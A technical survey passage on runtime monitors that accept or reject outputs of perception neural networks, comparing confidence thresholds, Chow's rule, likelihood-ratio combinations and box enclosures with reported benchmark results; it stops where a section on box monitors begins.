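# Shapes of accept-or-reject decision boundaries for runtime monitors of neural networks

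## What a runtime monitor decides

A runtime monitor is a component that accepts or rejects each output of a neural network while the network is in use. Engineers add one where a wrong output could do harm and testing beforehand cannot cover every situation the system will face, as with a pedestrian detector in a car or a runway detector in an aircraft approaching to land. The rest of the system receives only the accepted outputs. When the monitor rejects an output, the system has to fall back on something else, often a human operator or the brakes.

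A monitor accepts the inputs that fall inside a certain region. In the simplest monitors, one cut-off on the network's own confidence determines the region's shape. In others, the designer fits a box, an ellipsoid or some less regular surface around the training data. There is no settled rule for choosing a shape. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) report that the best method and the best network layer vary by dataset, and that researchers have not converged on guidelines.

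### The network and its outputs

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write a trained network as a chain of functions, one for each layer:

$$f = f^L \circ f^{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ f^2 \circ f^1$$

Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For an input $x$, layer $l$ outputs a feature vector $h$, and the space of all such vectors is that layer's feature space. Early layers hold fine detail of the raw image, while later ones hold something closer to its interpretation, so a designer who monitors feature vectors also has to choose a layer.

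The last layer of a classifier produces one number $z_k$ for each class $k$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability and uses that probability, called the maximum softmax probability, as its confidence. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network knows, so the network can be confident about an input that belongs to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it predicted a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

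### The monitor's verdict and its four outcomes

The monitor adds a binary decision to the network's own. For a network $f$, the monitor is a function $m_f(x)$ that returns 0 to accept the network's output and 1 to reject it, but does not replace a rejected output with a better one.

In a conventional control system, a monitor can often check a safety rule directly, for instance by comparing the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor for a perception network can't check the output this way, because the true answer, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road, isn't available while the car is moving. It must use indirect evidence instead. It may compare the output with another sensor or with the previous frame, or it may examine the network's own activations. The literature on boundary shape deals mostly with activations and the scores computed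 from them.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) classifies rejectors by how much they share with the predictor. A rejector that uses only the input works with any network, but it can't exploit what the network gets wrong, as a rejector that uses the network's output or internal values can. A designer can also train the predictor and rejector as a single model so that each adapts to the other, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to the rejector then requires retraining the whole model.

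Setting the monitor's verdict against the truth gives four outcomes:

| Network's output | Monitor's verdict | Outcome | Name for its share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Correct acceptance | none in common use |
| Correct | Reject | False alarm | Availability cost |
| Wrong or unsafe | Reject | Correct rejection | Safety gain |
| Wrong or unsafe | Accept | Missed detection | Residual hazard |

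The names in the last column come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In their general form, all three are differences in expected future rewards. Safety gain and availability cost compare the system with and without the monitor, while residual hazard compares the monitored system with one whose network is always right. If every error counts the same, each of the three becomes a share of all inputs, and safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, whatever the monitor does. A monitor can only move errors from the last row of the table to the row above it, and it usually raises some false alarms in doing so.

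Counting every error the same ignores how much harm each one can do. Misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit is more likely to kill someone than misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit. Tasks other than classification also need a definition of error. A network that predicts a steering angle is almost always off by some amount, so the designer has to decide how large a deviation counts as wrong.

Papers on runtime monitors use the word "positive" in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues call a rejected invalid input a true positive, so their false positive is a false alarm. Hendrickx and colleagues define a rejector with the opposite sign, where a positive value means that the prediction is accepted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses "true positive" in two nearly opposite senses, for a predicted box that matches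 a real runway when it evaluates the runway detector, and for an image with a bad prediction that the monitor rejected when it evaluates the monitor. The terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" avoid this ambiguity.

### What the monitor has to catch

The table takes for granted that the monitor's job is to catch wrong outputs. Much of the literature sets it a different job.

One candidate is an input outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a car, these might cover road types, speeds and weather. Dario and colleagues quote EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which defines the ODD as the conditions for which engineers designed a particular component, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits. A monitor can check some of these conditions with simple rules on position or altitude. Others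 are harder to express as rules. For example, a requirement that excludes fog does not specify which images count as foggy. Cheng and colleagues note that in complex systems the training data is often the only full statement of the ODD.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those that did not come from the distribution that produced the training data, because networks tend to do worse on them than on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which did. But the edge of the distribution is hard to find. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, classes new kinds of object, random noise, gradual drift and deliberate attacks all as OOD. The edge is unclear even for one kind of gradual change. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues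 (2022) brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in steps. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images have plainly changed after the first step, yet the network still classifies most of them correctly, and Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether they are OOD.

Their alternative starts from the particular network. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The scope of the network $f$ is the set of inputs on which it agrees with the ground truth:

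$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The perfect monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others, so it never produces a false alarm or a missed detection. Retraining the network or changing its architecture changes the scope, and therefore the perfect monitor. Whether an input is OOD, by contrast, depends only on the training data, not on the network trained on it.

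Two of the CIFAR-10 pictures show that being OOD differs from being outside the model's scope. One is a photograph of a cat at the strongest brightness setting, far from anything in the training set, which the network still labels "cat". It is OOD but within the model's scope, so a monitor that rejects exactly the OOD inputs raises a false alarm on it. The other is an unaltered photograph of a frog from the test set, which the network misclassifies. It is ID but out of scope, and the same monitor accepts it. Rejecting an OOD input is guaranteed to be correct only when the object belongs to a class the network has no label for, since no output can then be right. Even if every OOD input were of this kind, the monitor would still miss the network's errors on ID inputs.

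Guérin and colleagues conclude that OMS is the real target and OOD a proxy for it. In their experiments, OOD labels give a misleading picture of how safe a monitor is. Their argument is convincing for anyone whose concern is wrong outputs, but nobody can compute $\mathcal{D}_f$ during operation, because $\Omega$ is unknown there. The set is available only on labelled test data. There are also reasons to reject an input that have nothing to do with whether the network is right. Dario and colleagues, who built separate ODD, OOD and OMS monitors for runway detection, hold that data from outside the ODD should never reach the network, even if its output would have been correct.

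The same authors also sort monitors by what they read. They call any monitor that examines the network's activations or outputs an OMS monitor, even if its inventors presented it as an OOD detector, as was the case for most monitors on feature vectors. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways to evaluate a monitor, and say that the methods themselves do not differ. Their usage is safer for questions about shape, because the same box or ellipsoid can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

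### Every threshold draws a boundary

Most monitors compute a score, a single number for each input, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a monitor computes the score $s(h)$ from the feature vector $h$ and accepts the input when the score is at least $t$. The score and threshold then determine a boundary in feature space, even if nobody specified one directly. The accepted region is the set of all $h$ with $s(h) \ge t$, and if the score is continuous, the region's boundary lies in the level set where $s(h) = t$.

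The network's own confidence makes a good first case. In the usual classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. With two classes, a little algebra on the softmax formula shows that the confidence reaches $t$ exactly when

$$|z_1 - z_2| \ge \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.9 the right-hand side is about 2.2. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is a weighted sum of the features, so the decision boundary is two parallel flat surfaces in feature space. The monitor rejects the slab between them, where the classes meet, and accepts the half-spaces on either side. These half-spaces have no outer limit, so a feature vector far beyond anything in the training data gets a confidence close to 1 if it lies in the right direction. With more classes the surfaces bend, but the rejected region still runs along the borders between classes.

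Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a zone where the model cannot tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in training. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction. Hendrickx and colleagues draw the rejected zone for ambiguity as a strip around the border between the classes. For novelty, they draw a closed line around the training data, and the monitor rejects everything outside it. A confidence threshold $t$ on a two-class network can produce the strip, but no value of $t$ produces the closed line in the last hidden layer.

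The converse also holds: a monitor that looks like pure geometry is a threshold on some score. Take a box, with a lower limit $m_i$ and an upper limit $M_i$ for each feature $i$. Define the score as the largest amount by which any feature oversteps its limits,

$$s(h) = \max_i \, \max(m_i - h_i,\; h_i - M_i)$$

This score measures how unusual $h$ is, so the monitor accepts low scores. Accepting when $s(h) \le 0$ gives the box, and accepting when $s(h) \le \delta$ extends the box by $\delta$ on every side.

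Choosing between "a threshold" and "a complex boundary" means choosing which score to cut and what shape its level sets have. The threshold $t$ selects one of those level sets. As $t$ rises, the accepted region shrinks, and inputs drop out in an order fixed by the score. If a wrong output has a higher score than a correct one, no threshold can reject the wrong output and keep the correct one, so the monitor needs a different score to do that. Replacing a score by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function of it, changes only the cut-off value.

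The shape also depends on where one looks. The later layers compute the confidence from the feature vector of any earlier layer by a fixed rule, so one confidence threshold draws a boundary in the feature space of every layer at once. The pair of flat surfaces in the last hidden layer can correspond to something very crumpled further back. (A monitor that also uses another sensor or earlier frames has its boundary in a larger space that includes those measurements.)

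Most of the shapes in use belong to a few families. A half-space accepts every feature vector on one side of a flat surface. A box accepts a vector if each feature lies between its own two limits. An ellipsoid accepts vectors within a set distance of a centre, using a distance that accounts for how the features spread and vary together. Neighbourhoods accept a vector if it is close enough to a stored training example. A learned surface takes its shape from a second classifier trained on examples of what to accept and what to reject. Designers also combine regions, for instance by using a separate box for each cluster of training data, which leaves out the gaps between clusters that a single box would cover.

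### What a rejection sets off

A monitor with an empty accepted region has no missed detections because it rejects every output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out the vehicle version of this solution, "always brake and stop". It adds a softer requirement that any correction should disturb the original system as little as possible, but notes that such disturbance is hard to measure. When the accepted region is not empty, a higher confidence threshold lowers the error rate among accepted outputs, if the score is good, but also increases the number of rejections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise counts unnecessary interventions against the driving monitor it evaluates, because they make the perception component less available.

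The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues observe that for tasks that depend on vision, it is hard to design the natural fallback, a simpler controller that works without the network. The remaining options are handing over to a human, which is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking, which is dangerous on a motorway. Delay adds to the danger. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames, so a monitor that needs several frames to decide may reject the output too late for the brakes to help.

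Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Most of the drives included an artificial fault in the camera image. When they judged the monitor frame by frame against the detector's errors, its availability cost was only 0.065. They then let each rejection stop the car. Without the monitor, 15% of the drives would have had an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the car's running time by 80%, a much larger loss than the frame-by-frame figure suggested. Some of that loss comes from the set-up, in which a car that braked stayed still until the end of the drive, even after a false alarm. A car that could move off again would lose less.

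Their drone example is more difficult because a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. A drone that has lost its position picks a landing site from a camera image. The monitor re-examines each candidate at higher resolution and rejects those that seem to contain a road or building. If it rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good site can therefore leave only worse ones, and in some cases it made the landing more dangerous than it would have been without a monitor.

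## When a single confidence threshold is enough

How readily a monitor should reject an output depends on how much harm a rejection does. Suppose that acting on a wrong output has a loss of 1, rejecting any output has a loss of $c$, and accepting a correct output has a loss of 0. If an unnecessary stop does a tenth of the harm of a wrong output, $c$ is 0.1. For losses of this kind, Chow's rule specifies exactly when to reject. It is named after C. Chow, who published a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

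### Chow's rule

The rule uses the conditional risk of an input, which is the expected loss of the network's prediction on it:

$$r(x) = \sum_y p_I(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, f(x))$$

Here $p_I(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right label for $x$ under the distribution that produced the training data, and $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the loss from predicting $f(x)$ when the right label is $y$. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

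Accepting the output on $x$ incurs an average loss of $r(x)$, and rejecting it incurs a loss of $c$. Rejecting when $r(x) > c$ and accepting otherwise minimizes the average loss on each input. This rule therefore also minimizes the total loss, however often each input occurs, so no box, ellipsoid or learned surface can do better.

If the softmax probabilities are right and all errors are equally bad, $r(x)$ equals one minus the confidence. The monitor can then apply Chow's rule with a single confidence threshold of $1 - c$, which is 0.9 when $c$ is 0.1.

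A single threshold can work even if the confidences aren't accurate probabilities, as long as higher confidence goes with lower conditional risk. For example, if the designer wants at least 90% accuracy and the network is right only 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.97, the designer can move the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97. But suppose the training data covered both day and night, and a confidence of 0.97 means 90% accuracy by day but 70% by night. No single threshold then suits both, because a threshold of 0.97 accepts night images that the monitor should reject, and a higher one rejects day images that it should accept.

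Unequal losses cause a similar problem. Suppose that misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit has a loss of 5 and any other error has a loss of 1. The network gives "30 limit" a probability of 0.9 on two images, but the remaining 0.1 goes to "stop" on the first and "20 limit" on the second. The conditional risk $r(x)$ is therefore 0.5 for the first image and 0.1 for the second. With $c = 0.2$, the monitor should reject only the first, but a threshold on the highest probability would accept both or reject both. The monitor can instead apply the threshold to $r(x)$, which it can compute from the full list of softmax probabilities.

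### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Chow's rule assumes that $x$ comes from the training distribution. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier for types of pet that receives a photograph of a car. Any label it predicts is wrong, so the true risk of accepting the output is 1. The conditional risk can't reflect this because it averages only over pet labels. Training doesn't supply a sensible value either, because it minimises average loss over the training images. This pulls the softmax probabilities towards the right ones where there are training images but doesn't directly constrain them elsewhere.

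With two classes, a confidence threshold accepts feature vectors in two unbounded half-spaces. If $z$ is the difference between the two logits, a threshold of 0.9 accepts when $|z|$ exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2. A feature vector with $z = 3$ has a confidence of 0.953. If the logits have no constant term, doubling every feature doubles $z$ to 6 and raises the confidence to 0.998. At ten times the original length, $z$ is 30 and the confidence differs from 1 by about $10^{-13}$. If the vector instead moves parallel to the boundaries of the half-spaces, $z$ and the confidence stay the same, so the monitor can't detect the change.

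Raising the threshold only widens the rejected slab. Its surfaces lie at $|z| = 4.6$ for a threshold of 0.99 and at $|z| = 6.9$ for 0.999.

The geometry doesn't show how many real OOD images fall in the accepted half-spaces. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) measured how well confidence separates images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from several kinds of OOD image. Given a random ImageNet image and a random OOD image, the ImageNet image has the higher confidence 72% of the time for their hardest OOD set and 88% for their easiest. Confidence therefore helps somewhat against OOD inputs, but a threshold on it still accepts many of them.

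### Why an OOD score can make things worse

Xia and Bouganis explain why replacing the confidence with a score designed to detect OOD inputs can make the monitor worse. A score that is low for both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs counts as a poor OOD detector, but a monitor that aims to catch wrong outputs should reject both groups.

They tested this with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The network was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Energy separated OOD from ID images better than confidence did because it gave misclassified ID images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better than confidence at separating OOD images from correct predictions, and it was worse at separating misclassified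 images from them, so using energy instead of confidence in a monitor would let more errors through.

The same trade-off appears across the OOD scores that Franc and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the error rate among accepted ID outputs was 6.95% for confidence, 10.73% for the largest logit before softmax, which was the best of the other scores, and 11.32% for ASH, a method that alters the activations before it computes a score. Yet when the OOD inputs were photographs of textures, ASH ranked ID above OOD 97% of the time, against 82% for confidence. This is a reason to use both kinds of score in a monitor that has to deal with both kinds of error.

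### The best rule for a mixture of inputs

The cost argument behind Chow's rule extends to a mixture. Let $p_I(x)$ be the probability density of the ID inputs and $p_O(x)$ that of the OOD inputs. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs during operation, and let accepting one of them cost $L$. Rejecting an ID input still costs $c$, and rejecting an OOD input is free. At a given $x$, accepting is cheaper when

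$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,L < (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,c$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ gives

$$r(x) + \frac{\pi L}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < c, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

The likelihood ratio $g(x)$ measures how much more probable the input is under the OOD source than under the ID one. If there are no OOD inputs, $\pi$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, the monitor should add a multiple of $g(x)$ to the conditional risk and threshold the sum.

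This version requires a value for $\pi$, which designers rarely know and which may change from day to day. Franc and colleagues therefore state the problem without it. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the monitor accepts $x$. They measure a monitor by three quantities:

- $\mathrm{tpr}(a)$, the share of ID inputs that it accepts
- $\mathrm{fpr}(a)$, the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, which are missed detections here and not false alarms
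- $R_S(a)$, the average loss on the ID inputs that it accepts

The designer sets a minimum acceptance rate $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}$ for ID inputs and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for how much accepted OOD inputs matter compared with errors on ID inputs. The best monitor solves

$$\min_a\; (1-\alpha)\,R_S(a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{fpr}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{tpr}(a) \ge \mathrm{tpr}_{\min}$$

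Their theorem states that, for $\alpha$ below 1, a threshold on the following score is optimal:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

The monitor accepts $x$ if $s(x)$ is below a cut-off $\lambda$ and rejects it if $s(x)$ is above. To meet the target acceptance rate, it may have to accept some inputs that score exactly $\lambda$ at random, but only if there are many of them. The boundary is a straight line in the plane with axes $r$ and $g$. The result holds for any classifier, so a designer can apply it to an existing network.

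The proof starts with a monitor that accepts more ID inputs than it has to. Multiplying every acceptance probability by the same factor below 1 brings the acceptance rate down to $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}$. The average loss on accepted ID inputs stays the same, because the mix of accepted inputs hasn't changed, and the share of accepted OOD inputs can only fall. It is therefore enough to look at monitors that accept exactly $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}$ of the ID inputs. For those monitors the objective becomes

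$$\int \left[\frac{1-\alpha}{\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}}\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \alpha\,p_O(x)\right] a(x)\,dx$$

The bracket is the amount that accepting $x$ adds to the objective being minimized, and $p_I(x)$ is the amount it adds to the acceptance rate. To reach the required rate with the smallest objective, the monitor accepts inputs in increasing order of the bracket divided by $p_I(x)$. Multiplying this ratio by the constant $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}/(1-\alpha)$ to simplify it gives $s(x)$. The cut-off $\lambda$ is the value of $s(x)$ at which the monitor reaches the required rate.

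At $\alpha = 0$, the weight on $g$ is zero and the score is the conditional risk, as in Chow's rule. At $\alpha = 1$, errors on ID inputs no longer count, and the best score is $g$ alone. This is the classical Neyman–Pearson problem from statistics, where the goal is to accept a fixed share of ID inputs and as few OOD inputs as possible. Most work on OOD detection addresses this problem. Between the two extremes, neither the conditional risk nor the likelihood ratio is generally optimal by itself.

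### Two inputs that confidence ranks the wrong way round

Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min} = 0.9$. The weight on $g$ is $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9$. Consider two inputs:

| | Conditional risk $r$ | Likelihood ratio $g$ | Score $s = r + 0.9g$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.70 |
| Input B | 0.02 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.98 |

Input A is an ordinary but ambiguous image, with a confidence of 0.70. Input B has a confidence of 0.98 but is twice as probable under the OOD source as under the ID one. The optimal monitor accepts A and rejects B for any cut-off between 0.345 and 1.82. A confidence threshold can't do this, because any threshold low enough to accept A also accepts B.

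The optimal monitor's ranking of A and B depends on how much accepted OOD inputs matter. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight drops to 0.1, the scores become 0.305 for A and 0.22 for B, and the optimal monitor prefers B, as the confidence threshold does. The ranking reverses at $\alpha \approx 0.14$. A confidence threshold performs almost as well as the optimal rule when OOD inputs do little harm or when nearly all of them have low confidence.

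### A line, a curve and a rectangle

A designer who has two scores still has to combine them. Besides the straight line, researchers have proposed a curve and a rectangle.

The curve is that of SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, the method of Xia and Bouganis. Let $S_1$ be the confidence and $S_2$ a second score that tends to be lower on OOD inputs. For $S_2$ they use either the sum of the absolute feature values or a score that measures how far the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary. They combine the two as

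$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

and accept an input when $C$ is high enough. (Here $a$ is a constant.) The first bracket is the estimated risk, and the second multiplies it by a penalty. They set $a$ three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on ID data, and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. An input with an average $S_2$ then has its risk multiplied by 1.05. At three standard deviations below the mean the factor is 2, and at six it is 21. Among ordinary inputs the method behaves almost exactly like a confidence threshold, and the second score takes effect only when it is unusually low.

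The rectangle comes from Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), who give each score its own threshold in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. The monitor accepts an input only if it passes both an OOD check and a confidence check.

In the plane of $r$ and $g$, a line with a weight of 0.9 on $g$ and a cut-off of 0.36 accepts a triangle that reaches 0.36 on the $r$ axis and 0.4 on the $g$ axis. A rectangle with the same two limits also accepts the corner that the line cuts off. An input with $r = 0.33$ and $g = 0.35$ is fairly bad on both counts and has a combined score of 0.645, but the rectangle accepts it because it checks each value separately. To accept no more ID inputs than the line does, the rectangle needs tighter limits, and then it rejects some inputs that are poor on one count and very good on the other.

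SIRC's curve falls towards the $g$ axis as $g$ grows but never meets it, so SIRC accepts an input with any value of $g$ if its confidence is close enough to 1. The line rejects every input with $g$ above 0.4, whatever its confidence. This difference could matter a great deal in the half-spaces of the two-class example, where confidence approaches 1 as distance grows.

Xia and Bouganis rejected a straight-line boundary because, in their plots, catching more OOD inputs with it meant missing many more ID errors. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact conditional risk and the exact likelihood ratio. Their second score varies a lot among ID inputs for reasons unrelated to errors, so adding it to the confidence scrambles the order of those inputs. Adding the exact likelihood ratio changes their order very little if ID and OOD inputs are easy to tell apart, because the ratio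 is then close to zero for most ID inputs.

The shape of a boundary also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose the second score is $u = -\ln g$, which is closer to what a distance in feature space measures. The optimal boundary $r + 0.9\,g = \lambda$ then becomes $r = \lambda - 0.9\,e^{-u}$. For large $u$, where inputs are clearly ID, this is nearly a fixed limit on $r$, which is a confidence threshold. The boundary bends sharply as $u$ falls. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to behave in much the same way, so a curve and a straight line can be nearly the same rule on different axes.

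### What the shapes achieve on ImageNet

Franc and colleagues compared the line and SIRC on a pretrained ResNet-50, using 45,000 ImageNet validation images as ID data and five OOD sets. Two of the OOD sets are near, meaning their images resemble ImageNet's. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 related categories, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-checked images, including marbled newts, which are OOD even though common newts are an ImageNet class. The other three sets are far: plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied selection called OpenImage-O.

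To estimate $g$, they trained a logistic regression on the classifier's features to tell ImageNet images from half of each OOD set, and tested on the other half. The figures below are risk areas in percent, where lower is better. Risk area is the weighted risk from the theorem with $\alpha = 0.5$, averaged over all values of $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min}$. The line uses the weight from the theorem, and SIRC uses the settings that Xia and Bouganis recommend.

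| OOD images | Line | SIRC | Confidence alone | Likelihood ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 6.10 | 13.24 | 17.47 | 14.14 |
| NINCO (near) | 8.05 | 10.94 | 13.59 | 14.04 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 4.35 | 6.39 | 9.35 | 11.22 |
| Textures (far) | 4.48 | 10.49 | 12.15 | 11.75 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 7.37 | 8.59 | 11.05 | 14.00 |

The likelihood ratio alone does worse than confidence on three of the five sets, because it can't detect in-distribution errors. A weighted sum of the two, with the right weight, cuts the area by a third to almost two thirds compared with confidence alone.

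SIRC's larger areas come partly from its settings. When Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test images, SIRC's area on SSB-hard fell from 13.24 to 6.59, against 5.88 for the line. On NINCO, SIRC's area was slightly smaller than the line's (6.61 against 6.67), although they describe the line as consistently better. The theorem allows this because $r$ and $g$ are estimates here. The tuned line remained clearly better only on textures, with an area of 4.23 against SIRC's 7.45.

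These figures are close to a best case. A deployer rarely has a clean sample of the OOD images the system will meet, and Franc and colleagues say this ratio is impossible to obtain in practice, though they also learn it from unlabelled data, which is more realistic. A ratio learned from textures also may not work for fog. The logarithm of the estimated ratio is a weighted sum of the features, so a threshold on it can add only one more flat cut to the accepted region. The region can still extend without limit on the ID side of that cut.

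Replacing the learned ratio with off-the-shelf OOD scores gives very different results. On the near sets, the best SIRC combination reached 16.99 on SSB-hard and 12.96 on NINCO, and the best line reached 17.40 and 13.37. Neither shape improved much on confidence alone, which had about 17.4 and 13.5. On the far sets, the best lines reached 6.76, 6.95 and 8.66, which was better than SIRC at 7.70, 9.54 and 9.80 and much better than confidence alone.

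Most of that far-set gain came from the OOD score. ASH alone had an area of 7.03 on textures, and adding confidence with the theorem's weight lowered it only to 6.95. That weight is right if the second score is a likelihood ratio, but ASH is on a different scale and probably outweighed the confidence. Tuning the weight on the test images lowered the area to 5.91. A designer who combines confidence with an ordinary OOD score therefore has to fit the weight on data rather than take it from the formula.

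Across these experiments, the quality of the second score mattered more than the shape of the boundary. On SSB-hard, replacing an off-the-shelf score with the learned ratio lowered the linear boundary's result from 17.40 to 6.10, while the best linear and best curved boundaries built on off-the-shelf scores differed by 0.41.

### What a second threshold adds

Li and colleagues tested the rectangle on the same family of OOD sets, part of a benchmark called OpenOOD. They use two measures. The first, DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring"), combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those inputs divided by the number of all ID inputs. For a given pair of thresholds, F1 is

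$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and DS-F1 is the highest value over all pairs. Recall counts misclassified ID inputs in its denominator, so even a perfect monitor stays below 100%. For a network with 77.3% accuracy the ceiling is about 87%.

The second measure, DS-AURC, is the area under the curve of risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of ID inputs that the monitor accepts. Risk is the share of accepted inputs that are misclassified or OOD. Many threshold pairs give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest risk.

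The table compares confidence alone with the best result from pairing confidence with a second score. Li and colleagues tried more than a dozen second scores on the first two networks and eight on the third, and the best one differs from cell to cell. F1 is in percent (higher is better), and the areas are in thousandths (lower is better).

| Network and ID data | OOD sets | F1, confidence alone | Best DS-F1 | Area, confidence alone | Best DS-AURC |
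|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 202.4 | 196.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 367.6 | 313.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 98.1 | 77.3 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near | 75.42 | 76.82 | 168.3 | 146.4 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far | 84.38 | 85.33 | 48.1 | 39.3 |

On the first two networks, a second threshold reduces the area by 15% and 21% on far OOD images, but by only 3% and 6% on near ones. Li and colleagues conclude that OOD scores add little to confidence when the OOD images resemble the training data. Their results for DINOv3, a large and more recent vision model, weaken that conclusion, because the area falls by 13% on near images and 18% on far ones. F1 improves slightly more on near images than on far ones. Better features may make existing OOD scores useful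 on near OOD images too.

Both measures are computed with the pair of thresholds that performs best on the evaluation set itself. This favours two thresholds, because one of the available pairs sets the OOD threshold so low that it rejects nothing, leaving only the confidence threshold. Two scores therefore can't do worse than one, even if the second consists of random numbers. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it applies to the search and not to a monitor in use. On CIFAR-100 with near OOD images, most second scores have a DS-F1 between 67.42 and 67.46, practically the value for confidence alone, which suggests that the search found almost no use for the second threshold.

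One reported result violates the guarantee. The rectangle is symmetric in its two scores, so exchanging their roles should change nothing. DS-F1 on near images is 67.46 when ViM, which uses both logits and features, is the OOD score and confidence is the ID score. It drops to 47.25 when the roles are exchanged, far below the 67.42 for confidence alone. The search covers only a finite grid of thresholds, which may have missed the useful ones.

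Li and colleagues ran a fairer test by fixing the thresholds before looking at the test data. They paired confidence with ReAct, an OOD score computed after limiting unusually large activations, and chose thresholds on a mix of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images. They then tested on CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits.

| Monitor | F1 with validation thresholds | F1 with the best thresholds for the test set |
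|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair of scores kept a lead of 1.1 points over the better single score. But it lost 5.9 points because its thresholds came from a different kind of OOD image, and it did worse than confidence alone could have done with the right threshold. The best confidence threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation images and 0.371 on the test images.

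## Enclosing accepted features in boxes, polytopes and activation patterns

An enclosure such as a box bounds the set of feature vectors it accepts, unlike a confidence threshold. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, fitted several boxes to the training data of each class, and most of the later enclosures described here change one step of their method.

### The box monitor step by step

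The designer builds the monitor once, after training the network:

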